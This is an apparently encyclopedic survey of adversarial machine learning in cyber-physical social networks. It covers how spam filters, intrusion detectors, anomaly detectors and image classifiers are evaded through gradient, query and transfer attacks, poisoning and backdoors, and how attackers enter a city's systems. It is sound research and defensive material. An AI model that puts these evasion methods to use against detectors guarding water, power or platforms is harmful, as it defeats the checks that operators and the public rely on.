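# Adversarial security of machine learning in cyber-physical social networks

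## Cyber-physical social networks and the classifiers inside them

A cyber-physical social network consists of machinery that networked computers monitor and control, the people who use that machinery, and the online networks those people use to inform one another. A modern city is a common example. Its water company, grid operator, car owners and social platforms can all use classifiers, which are trained models that assign an input to a class such as "normal" or "attack". Outsiders supply some of the inputs, such as road signs, network packets and posts. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can manipulate a model's inputs or training to cause errors, and what defenders can do about it.

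### The machine and its people

Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the older part of the name, "cyber-physical system", around 2006, according to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015). Lee defines such a system by its feedback loop, in which embedded computers monitor and control a physical process, and the process in turn affects their calculations. He traces the idea back before digital control, to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and Wiener's wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which used analog circuits and mechanical parts for computing. "Cyber" here comes from the Greek for helmsman and refers to steering, and Lee warns against confusing the term with cybersecurity.

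The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a more practical account in its *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, which describes a chain of sensing, computation and actuation. An actuator is any device that acts on the world, such as a pump, valve, circuit breaker or brake. The chain joins the engineering traditions of information technology, which moves and processes data, and operational technology, which runs equipment. Combining them brings timing constraints, since an otherwise correct command can be wrong if it arrives late. The framework also tells engineers to expect behaviour that no single component produces on its own, such as a traffic jam.

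Early work on cyber-physical systems treated people as outsiders who interact with the machine, according to *Systemic formalisation of Cyber-Physical-Social System (CPSS)* (Yilma, Panetto and Naudet, 2021), a review of 122 papers. As smartphones spread, researchers began to treat the people carrying them as sensors whose observations the system could combine with its other measurements. More recent work treats people as components of the system who both supply and consume information and services. This makes a considerable difference to security, because people in this role can not only feed the system false information but also receive it and do damage by acting on it.

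In January 2017 NIST's website already counted human components among the parts of an ordinary cyber-physical system, and *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) argues that every such system has a social dimension, since even a highly automated one has people who set its goals and disturb its operation. Adding the word "social" is still useful because it brings in people's dealings with each other. Sobb, Turnbull and Moustafa (2023) draw the line roughly there in *A Holistic Review of Cyber–Physical–Social Systems*. Their example of a plain cyber-physical system is a factory whose workers make limited, predefined decisions, while their example with the social layer is a disaster relief effort, which has to weigh many sensors together with unstructured reports from groups of people.

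Not everyone draws the line there, and usage is loose. *Understanding Data-Driven Cyber-Physical-Social System (D-CPSS) Using a 7C Framework in Social Manufacturing* attributes the compound concept to Wang, who divided it into physical space, cyberspace and the physical, mental and artificial worlds. Yilma and colleagues later found eleven competing terms, including "human-in-the-loop cyber-physical system" and "social internet of things". Even among papers that use the standard name, they found five families of definition, centred on command and control, social sensing, self-organisation, big data and networking. The networking family joins cyber-physical systems to platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, and it comes closest to the sense of "cyber-physical social network". The acronym CPSS is also ambiguous. In *A Methodology for the Design of Application-Specific Cyber-Physical Social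 Sensing Co-Simulators*, its last two letters stand for "social sensing".

Yilma and colleagues propose a formal definition. A system qualifies if it has at least one physical component that senses and acts, one cyber component that computes and one social component, with some relation linking all of them. Their scheme allows seven types of relation: three within a layer (software to software, machine part to machine part, person to person), three between a pair of layers, and one across all three layers. A cyber-physical relation yields a cyber-physical system, while a cyber-social relation yields something like a social network. The scheme is a workable inventory of which parts connect, but it has no term for how strongly or quickly one part acts on another, so nobody could use it to calculate how far an error would travel.

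Researchers have mostly studied the layers separately. Xia and Ma (2012), in *Building Smart Communities with Cyber-Physical Systems*, saw a growing trend towards convergence with social computing. Eleven years later, Sobb and colleagues searched the Scopus database and found roughly 500 papers on cyber-physical-social systems, compared with 25,000 on cyber-physical systems. Every query that combined cyber-physical-social systems with several of their other topics at once returned nothing. The search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, so it could have missed relevant work that used different terms. Still, the results fit the general pattern, in which researchers who study detectors for power grids and those who study spam filters use different data and publish in different places. Most claims about how the layers interact are therefore inferences from work on one layer at a time.

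### One city, four classifiers

*Smart Cities as Cyber-Physical Social Systems* (2016) lists transport, energy distribution, emergency response and social activities among the services of a smart city. Such a city might have a control centre for water and power, a network intrusion detector that guards the centre's communications, cars with driver assistance, and a social platform that filters messages. Each of these would contain at least one trained model.

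| Classifier | What it reads | What it decides | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector in the control centre | Tank levels, flows, pressures, voltages, the state of pumps and breakers | Whether the readings fit the pattern of normal operation | An alarm on an operator's screen, or an automatic move to a safe state |
| Network intrusion detector | Packets, or summaries of connections between the centre, field devices and the outside | Whether traffic is normal or an attack | An alert to security staff, or a blocked connection |
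| Perception model in a car | Camera images, in some cars also radar or laser measurements | Which signs, lane markings, vehicles and people are present, and where | A warning to the driver, braking or steering |
| Message filter on the platform | Text, images and links, and the sender's history and contacts | Whether a message is acceptable, or spam, or the work of an automated account | Removal, reduced reach, suspension of the account, or review by a person |

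In a water system, for example, a sensor in a tank reports the water level over a network, where an intrusion detector examines the traffic. At the control centre, a controller compares the level with its target and starts or stops a pump. Meanwhile, an anomaly detector compares the level with the value that a model predicts from recent inflow and outflow, and raises an alarm if the gap between them, called the residual, stays large. The operator then has to judge whether the cause is a leak, a broken sensor or an attack, and may close a valve. If so, pressure drops in one district, the tank begins to fill, and the sensor reports the new level. In this arrangement, the controller acts on each reading whether or not the anomaly detector raises an alarm, so a false reading that the detector misses directly affects the pump.

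The social part of the loop starts when residents notice the drop in pressure and post about it. The platform's filter affects which posts other people see, and some of those people fill their bathtubs or drive out to buy bottled water. Water demand and traffic both rise, and these changes reach the control centre and the cars as new sensor data. The water half of this loop is ordinary control engineering, but the half that runs through the platform is inferred from how the parts work. The strength of that social half would depend on how many people believe a message and act on it.

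Such a city is also a system of systems, a term Yilma and colleagues take from systems engineering, because its parts can and do run independently under separate management. The water company does not see the platform's error rates, and the platform's operator has no reason to know the water level in a tank. Each owner tunes a classifier according to the consequences of errors in its own system.

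### Training, thresholds and errors

A classifier begins as a formula with adjustable numbers. Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021) explain in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* that in supervised learning, the training data pair each sample with its correct label, and the algorithm looks for a function that maps samples to labels. It adjusts the numbers until the loss, a measure of error on the training data, becomes small. An intrusion detector might learn this way from connections that analysts have marked as normal or hostile. Unsupervised learning works without labels. Anomaly detectors often rely on it because an operator such as a water company has years of records of normal operation but few or no recordings of attacks. The model learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs too much.

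Many models receive features, which are numbers that software computes from the real object. For a network connection, these could be its duration, the bytes sent each way and the number of similar connections in the past few seconds. For an account on the platform, they could be its age and how often it posts. Many modern neural networks instead take nearly raw data, such as the pixels of a camera image, and derive their own features. Either way, the classifier works with a list of numbers *x*, and two different real events that produce the same list get the same answer.

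The model usually gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*) for how suspicious it is, and the detector raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the decision threshold. A false alarm is a normal input that scores at or above *t*, and a missed attack is a hostile input that scores below it. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that do not. Raising *t* never increases the false-alarm rate and never decreases the miss rate, so changing the threshold cannot improve both. Improving both requires a better model or better features.

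Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who answer the alarms. Suppose the city's anomaly detector judges one minute of readings at a time, and that 10 of 100,000 minutes, about ten weeks, contain an attack. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, it catches 9 of the 10 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, some 14 a day. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, hides the problem: this detector scores about 99.0%, and one that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. The other measures that Olowononi and colleagues list are therefore needed: precision, the share of alarms that are real (here 0.9%); recall, the share of attacks caught (here 90%); and the F1-score, the harmonic mean of the two. An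 operator who gets 14 false alarms a day has good reason to raise the alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks.

The harm an error causes depends on where the classifier is used. A false alarm in a car can cause hard braking for no reason on a busy road, and one on the platform can lead to the removal of a genuine warning about the water supply. A false alarm is therefore not always less harmful than a missed detection.

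Developers estimate these rates on test data, which are samples kept out of training. Confusingly, "test time" in the security literature often means the period of actual use, and a "test sample" is any input that the finished model receives. Error rates from held-out data describe future performance only if future inputs resemble that data. An attacker deliberately breaks this condition by searching for inputs that the model gets wrong.

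### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning separates attacks that happen during training, when the model learns, from those that happen during deployment, when it classifies new data.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training samples, or tampers with the model's parameters during training, and the model learns something wrong. On the city's platform, a group might spend months marking its own spam as acceptable so that the next version of the filter learns to let it through.

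In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. For example, a sender might reword a fraudulent message until the filter passes it, or an intruder might falsify tank readings so that the residual stays below the threshold while the tank overflows. Both of these attacks go undetected, but evasion can also make a harmless input look hostile, which might lead a control-centre operator to shut down working equipment.

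In model extraction, the attacker instead tries to reconstruct how the deployed model works by sending it many inputs and collecting its answers. NIST classifies this as a privacy breach, because the attack leaks information about the model while the model keeps giving correct answers. The danger to the city comes later, when the attacker can use the copy to practise an evasion attack in private.

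These categories overlap. In a backdoor attack, which NIST counts as poisoning, the attacker plants a hidden rule during training and later triggers it with a particular pattern in the input, so the attack needs access to both stages. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host a model to traditional cybersecurity, and stealing an operator's password is not evasion, even if it opens the same valve. But in a cyber-physical system, ordinary intrusion and attacks on the model often go together, because an attacker may have to break into a network before they can alter a reading. NIST also treats predictive and generative systems separately, but notes that generative models do predictive tasks such as sentiment analysis. A language model that sorts the platform's messages into acceptable and unacceptable is working as a classifier.

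This report focuses on evasion from here on. An evasion attacker needs no access to the training process and can target equipment that is already installed, using the input that a city's classifiers have to accept from strangers.

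## Why a trained classifier can be evaded

A classifier's measured error rates hold in service only while its inputs come from the same distribution as its training data, and an evasion attacker deliberately changes the inputs so that they do not. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, distinguished this from ordinary drift, such as a seasonal change in water demand. A model that only keeps up with drift does not solve the problem, because an attacker's changes depend on the classifier, while drift has unrelated causes.

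### Lessons from spam filters

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their naive Bayes filter scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer gains something if the message gets through but incurs a penalty for each change to it, so the best plan is the set of changes with the smallest combined penalty that brings the total score below the threshold.

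They tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. Replacing words with synonyms was less effective but got 408 through. The filter blocked two legitimate messages both before and after the attack, so an operator who watched only false alarms would not have noticed the attack.

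Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best plan. It missed 93 spams in the word-adding attack and blocked no legitimate mail. This result assumes the spammer knows the original filter perfectly but does not know it has been replaced. When both sides kept adapting, the word-adding game never settled, because the same words gained and lost their value in alternate rounds.

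Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assumes an attacker who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. It proves that for a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can find an evading input at close to the lowest possible cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a word, and an equal cost for every change, the attacker can find an evading input that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this without fully working out how the classifier operates. That would be harder, because deciding whether a particular yes-or-no feature can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known.

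They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which chooses the weights that best separate the two classes instead of deriving them from word counts. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the attack needed a median of 34 changes and about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 12 changes and about 10,000 queries against maximum entropy. These medians exclude runs in which the algorithm never found a usable starting point. Across all the word lists, this happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

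In a companion paper, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter:

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first helpful words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
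| The most helpful words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in a public archive of spam worked even without testing. On unaltered mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes at the same false-alarm rate. But an attacker who could test words needed fewer of them to evade it, because it had put large weights on some of them. Someone choosing a filter by its accuracy on unaltered mail would therefore have picked the one that was easier to evade. Retraining on attacked messages brought both filters back to roughly their old performance, but the experiment did not test how the spammer might respond.

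### How small changes add up

Both of these filters are linear, so each computes a score *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w*·*x* is the sum of each feature *x*ᵢ times its weight *w*ᵢ. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by at most ε in either direction. Changing feature *i* by δᵢ changes the score by *w*ᵢδᵢ. The attacker can therefore reduce the score by up to ε|*w*ᵢ| by lowering the feature if its weight is positive and raising it if its weight is negative. These reductions add up, so the attacker can lower the score by as much as ε times the sum of all the |*w*ᵢ|.

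Take a hostile input whose score lies 0.5 above the alarm threshold, a gap called the margin, and a detector whose weights all have size 0.1. With 10 features, the weight sizes add up to 1, so the attacker has to change every feature by 0.5 to bring the score down to the threshold. With 100 features, they add up to 10, and a change of 0.05 in each is enough. If the attacker controls only 20 of the 100, the sizes of those weights add up to 2, and each of the 20 features has to change by 0.25. (The alarm still sounds at the threshold itself, so the attacker needs very slightly more in each case.)

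Random errors of the same size have far less effect. If noise moved each of the 100 features up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.05, a tenth of the margin. A detector can therefore work well with noisy sensors and still fail against a deliberate perturbation no larger than the noise.

The example assumes that the margin and the size of the weights stay fixed as the number of features grows, but training does not require this. If a training method spreads a fixed total weight, the sum of the |*w*ᵢ|, over more features, the extra features do not help the attacker. The difficulty of the attack depends on the margin divided by the total weight on the features the attacker can reach. The example also assumes that the attacker can change each feature independently, but physical measurements often depend on each other, as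 the flow out of a tank and the level in it do.

### Following the gradient

A classifier's gradient at an input lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the set of weights *w* everywhere, while for a nonlinear classifier it can vary from input to input. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used the gradient to attack nonlinear models too, including neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary between two classes as far as they can from the training samples on either side.

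The attack starts from a malicious sample and takes a small step in the direction that lowers its score. If the step takes the sample further from the original than a fixed limit, the attack moves it back to that limit. It repeats this until the score stops falling. It continues even after the sample crosses the threshold, because the defender could catch a sample that only just evades the classifier by adjusting the threshold slightly.

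Descending in this way can lead into regions that contain no training data. Training has done little to shape the score there, and the algorithm may reach a flat stretch and stop while the classifier still labels the sample malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a density term, which rewards resemblance to legitimate samples. The attacker minimises

*s*(*x*) − (λ/*m*) Σ *k*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*),

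where the sum runs over *m* known legitimate samples *x*ᵢ. The function *k* is large when *x* is close to *x*ᵢ and shrinks with distance, *h* sets how quickly it shrinks, and λ sets how much resemblance counts against a low score.

The attack was tested on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared. Because removing content can corrupt a PDF, the attack could only add keywords. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear SVM. Evading an SVM with a curved boundary took more additions, and neural networks seemed much more robust.

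Much of that apparent robustness came from a weakness in the attack. The networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave the algorithm no direction to follow. Adding the density term provided a direction, and the attack succeeded considerably more often against the networks and the curved SVM. The term hindered the attack on the linear SVM, where following the gradient alone already worked. An attack can therefore fail just because the search got stuck. Success also depends on how easily the attacker can turn the altered numbers back into a real object. Biggio and colleagues considered this straightforward for keyword counts but difficult for some other features, such as those based on short byte sequences.

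In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought the problem to the attention of image recognition researchers. They looked for the smallest perturbation *r* to an image *x* that would make a network give *x* + *r* a chosen wrong label, and often found one too small for a person to see. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they also observed that random sampling near an image finds such perturbations inefficiently, so they used a slow but reliable numerical optimiser.

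Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the training loss *J* with respect to the input and sets the perturbation to

η = ε sign(∇ₓ*J*).

Every feature moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For a linear two-class model, this is the worst-case perturbation derived above. Using it on a deep network means approximating the network as linear near the input.

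This approximation was good enough to cause high error rates in the networks of 2014. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate reached 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network, which had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits. In a demonstration on a colour photograph, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store.

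*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) notes that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches along the gradient-sign direction, rather than the small isolated pockets researchers had expected. The noise calculation above explains both this finding and the failure of random sampling. In a space with many features, almost every random direction leaves the score nearly unchanged, while a step in the gradient-sign direction changes it a lot, and a somewhat longer step usually still works.

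### Attacks that carry over to other models

The gradient attack as described needs a white-box attacker, who knows the model fully. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a perturbation made for one network could also fool another network trained on a different part of the data. Because of this transferability, an attacker without this knowledge can collect data similar to the target's, train a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on the surrogate and submit the perturbed input to the target. If the target returns answers, the attacker can use them to label the surrogate's training data.

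In the PDF experiments, attacks built on surrogates trained on only 100 samples, a fifth as many as the target had, evaded the target almost as often as attacks with full knowledge. These were grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knew the target's features and model type. Attacks can also transfer much less well. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a larger one trained on both clean images and adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made on the larger network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one, less than half the 89.4% caused by a direct attack. Examples made on the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the larger one.

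Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied larger image models and a commercial image-recognition service to which they had only black-box access. They found that examples meant to cause any error transferred readily, but that with earlier methods, examples meant to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced that label on another model. This limit does little to protect an intrusion detector with only two classes, "normal" and "attack", because any error on a hostile input is the one the attacker wants. Scarce data may protect industrial systems better, since anyone can download photographs to train a surrogate, but an attacker would usually have to steal a water company's sensor records.

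### Competing explanations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that researchers still have no consensus on why trained classifiers can be evaded. The main proposed explanations are local linearity, predictive but fragile features, high-dimensional geometry and a shortage of training data. These explanations are partly compatible but rest on different assumptions, and most of the evidence comes from images.

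Goodfellow and colleagues favoured linearity as the explanation. They argued that engineers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, and that the networks inherit the weakness of linear models. A direct test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts against the strict form of this idea. If a network were linear around an input, the original and its adversarial example would lie within the same linear piece of the function. In the test they lay in different pieces, and the function had more bends along the fast-gradient direction than along random ones. Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different image models were nearly at right angles, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that examples transfer because models learn similar weights. These results don't rule out the weaker claim that a linear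 approximation is often accurate enough for an attacker to use. For linear detectors, as many spam filters have been, the derivation needs no approximation, though the attacker changes a few whole words instead of making many tiny adjustments.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the problem to patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They altered training images so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network only on these images. The new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained information useful for the real task. This also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models, since different models trained on similar data can pick up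 the same fragile patterns. The experiment used images, but the spam results fit the idea well because the words that Lowd and Meek's attacker added were real signs of legitimate mail and were very easy to copy.

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, or even the main one. The features' representations have to overlap, so small changes to many unrelated features can add up to a large change in another. In toy models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition, so it is still an open question whether superposition causes the fragility of full-sized networks.

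The geometric explanation begins with concentration of measure, an effect that occurs in spaces of many dimensions. In a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 directions, a typical point lies about 100 units from the centre. Yet if a region of any shape contains half of the probability, at least 97.7% of all points lie inside it or within 2 units of it. If a classifier divides the cloud into two equal classes, a perturbation of length 2 is therefore enough to push nearly any input into the other class.

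*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that if a smooth function generates the data from many independent Gaussian variables, then every classifier, however trained, has small adversarial perturbations for most inputs. The assumption may be reasonable for photographs, but it suits industrial sensors less well. A plant may have hundreds of sensors whose readings mostly reflect a few causes, such as demand, inflow and the state of the pumps, so the number of independent variables can be small, and a pump that switches on or off does not change smoothly. Posts do not vary smoothly either, since the smallest possible change to a post is a whole character or word. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only a nearby input that the classifier labels normal. That input might really be normal, and so be of no use to an attacker who wants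 to overflow a tank.

Recent theory has developed the geometric account but has not removed these doubts. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the argument to attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class and reports experimental evidence that vulnerability depends on input dimension. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar mathematics to convolutional networks with random weights, which are easier to analyse than the trained networks used in practice.

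*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) places the excess dimensions in the model's categories instead of in the data. On this account, the set of inputs that a network accepts as examples of a concept extends in far too many directions, and robustness would require shrinking it. The paper also reviews two older geometric ideas. The first is that the decision boundary tilts so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. The second is that models behave well on realistic inputs but fail on others because training never covered them. This second idea resembles Biggio and colleagues' reason for adding a density term, but it cannot be the full explanation, since Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial examples also exist among realistic inputs. A water company's detector that checks whether readings are physically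 consistent can therefore catch unrealistic inputs, but it cannot catch a realistic input that the classifier gets wrong.

### Whether more data would help

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes whose data form round Gaussian clouds. There, a single training sample can be enough to learn a classifier with low ordinary error, but learning one that also withstands small changes to every feature takes a number of samples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. This growth rate does not carry over directly to sensor records and network traffic, which seldom form round clouds and whose successive readings depend on each other. The result still suggests that operators with few recorded attacks may have too little data to train a robust classifier.

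Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, asked the same question without assuming a particular distribution. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC learner, given enough independent samples, has a high probability of performing almost as well as the best classifier in a given family, whatever the distribution of the data. The number of samples needed depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with *n* features have a VC dimension of *n* + 1, so straight-line boundaries in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

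To include an attacker, Cullina and colleagues give each input a neighbourhood of altered versions that the attacker may submit instead. If a classifier gives different labels within that neighbourhood, they count its answer as wrong, because the attacker can always pick the version with the wrong label. This produces a new family of classifiers with its own "adversarial VC dimension", *D*. To come within α of the best achievable error under attack, with probability at least 1 − β, a learner needs at most

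*C* (*D* log(*D*/α) + log(1/β)) / α²

samples, where *C* is a constant. For linear classifiers and the usual limits on the size of a perturbation, *D* is still *n* + 1, the same as without an attacker. For other families it can be much larger or much smaller.

This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. Their clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning, so the robust task seems to need much more data in comparison, whereas the PAC bound has to cover the hardest distributions with or without an attacker. The bound also measures only how much worse the learned classifier performs under attack than the best one in its family. In the example with 100 features, if the attacker could overcome every linear detector's margin on hostile inputs, more data would only lead the learner to the best of these evadable detectors.

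The linear result requires the set of permitted changes to be convex and symmetric, so an attacker who can raise a reading by some amount can also lower it by the same amount. Bounded errors on a group of sensors satisfy this condition, but the PDF attack, which could only add keywords, does not. The theorem also covers an attacker with unlimited control over some features. If the attacker has this control over 20 of the 100 features, *D* falls from 101 to 81. The learner then needs fewer samples, but only because fewer classifiers are useful. The attacker can always force a wrong answer from a linear classifier that gives any weight to those 20 features, so only classifiers that ignore them remain useful.

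## Where an attacker can enter, and what the attacker can change

How hard a classifier is to evade depends partly on how many of its features the attacker controls, which depends largely on where the attacker enters. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) lists three entry points to a cyber-physical system: the physical layer of sensors and actuators, the network layer, and the trained models, which an attacker reaches indirectly through the other two. In the example city, an attacker can also enter through the social platform and the people.

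### The attack surface of the city

An attack surface is the set of points at which someone can influence a system against its owner's wishes. For the city, it looks roughly like this:

| Entry point | Access it takes | Features it reaches | Classifier that reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Presence in a public street | Pixels, and in some cars radar or laser measurements, of the altered object | Perception model in a car |
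| Sensors | Physical access to the device or its immediate surroundings | The readings of that sensor | Anomaly detector, or a car's perception model |
| Communication links | A position on the cable, radio channel or network between devices | Readings and commands in transit, and the number, size and timing of packets | Anomaly detector and intrusion detector |
| Gateways | A login or an unpatched flaw on a machine that joins two networks | Readings and traffic of every device behind the gateway | Anomaly detector and intrusion detector |
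| Model interfaces | The ability to submit inputs and see the answers | None directly, but the answers help in choosing changes elsewhere | Mainly the message filter |
| Accounts | An email address or phone number, or a stolen password | Account age, profile and posting rate | Message filter |
| Posts | An account | Text, images and links | Message filter |
| Social ties | Another user's consent, or several accounts under one person's control | The number and pattern of contacts | Message filter |
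| Crowd-sourced reports | Usually a phone and an app | The number, place and time of reported leaks, outages or traffic jams | Message filter, and the anomaly detector if the operator feeds reports into it |
| Human operators | A phone call, a message or a job at the company | Usually no features, but thresholds and the handling of alarms | All of them, indirectly |

The rows for sensors, links and gateways draw on Wang and colleagues. The rows for the platform, its users and the operators are inferred from how such services usually work.

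Some entry points are much easier to reach than others. Anyone can post on a platform that accepts messages from strangers, but to falsify a tank reading, an attacker has to visit the tank or break into the network. Breaking into the network can give the attacker much more control, because a gateway may forward the readings of most of the devices that the anomaly detector monitors. Wang and colleagues warn that companies are connecting old field equipment with weak security to their ordinary office networks, which gives attackers more devices to tamper with.

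At a model interface, an attacker learns which changes would work elsewhere but does not change anything. On the platform, a sender learns this whenever they can check whether a test message arrived. The water company's anomaly detector reports only to the control room, so an outsider would have to guess its output from what the operators do. The operators are also an entry point, since a caller who persuades them that a sensor is faulty may get them to ignore its alarms without altering any readings.

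### Goal, knowledge, capability and time

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and how much time they have. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attackers' goals into integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. Evasion violates integrity, because the model keeps running but gives the answer the attacker wants. An availability attack prevents people from getting a timely answer, for example by sending inputs that take a neural network an unusual amount of time and energy to process. Wang and colleagues also count a model as unavailable once it makes too many errors for anyone to rely on it. An attacker could therefore make the control room's detector unavailable by setting off enough false alarms, even if the detector never missed an attack.

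Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. The two that matter most for evasion are control over the deployed model's inputs and query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. The other four concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and its source code, and mainly serve poisoning attacks. Wang and colleagues measure capability more finely, by the share of features or devices that the attacker compromises. One attack they cite compromised 2 of 9 sensor readings from a water-treatment dataset, and another compromised 9 of 41 features of network traffic. Compromising more of them makes an attack more likely to succeed but also more likely to be noticed.

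The two taxonomies use "black-box" differently. For Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond its answers, and someone who knows the features and has data similar to the training data is a grey-box attacker. Wang and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker is already inside the network and listening, so the attacker may have some or all of the training data but doesn't know the model. Their grey-box attacker may also know the type of model and be able to query it. A success rate that Wang and colleagues report for a black-box attack can therefore depend on the attacker having a full copy of a company's sensor records.

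Wang and colleagues leave white-box attacks out of their survey because they consider complete knowledge of a model extremely rare in these systems. But their own taxonomy includes insiders who know the model's architecture, parameters and training data, and they point out that attackers can use most white-box methods through a surrogate model. Attackers might also learn about a model from leaks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a case at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, in which leaked information could have let an outsider download details of its models. White-box tests are useful even if such attackers are rare, because a defence that works only while its design is secret will fail once someone discovers the design. Vassilev and colleagues recommend them for this reason, as a test against the worst case.

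Some attackers have much less time than others. Someone rewording a fraudulent message can spend a week on it, but someone altering tank readings in transit has to intercept each reading, calculate a change and send the new value on without disturbing normal communication. They probably can't query the detector while doing so. Wang and colleagues conclude that this attacker has to prepare in advance, with a close replica of the detector and a second model trained to produce perturbations quickly. If the devices exchange data fast enough, the attack may fail because the calculation takes too long.

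### From numbers back to real objects

The gradient attacks in the previous section produce a new list of numbers, but an attacker usually has to submit a real program, packet or post. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the numbers the feature space and the real objects the problem space. A feature mapping φ converts an object *z* into its features, *x* = φ(*z*). The attacker needs to work back from the desired features to an object that has them, but often no formula does this, because several objects can share the same features and some lists of numbers correspond to no possible object.

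Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for the altered object. The attacker must be able to make the alteration, and might, for example, be able to add code to a program but not remove any. The object must keep its purpose, so a reworded scam still has to ask for money. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the alteration must survive any processing that comes before the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

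The changes that meet these conditions make up the feasible set. They are the changes an attacker can make without breaking physical law, protocol rules or the purpose of the attack. Expressed in features, the feasible set for an object *z* is

*F*(*z*) = { φ(*T*(*z*)) − φ(*z*) : *T* meets all four conditions },

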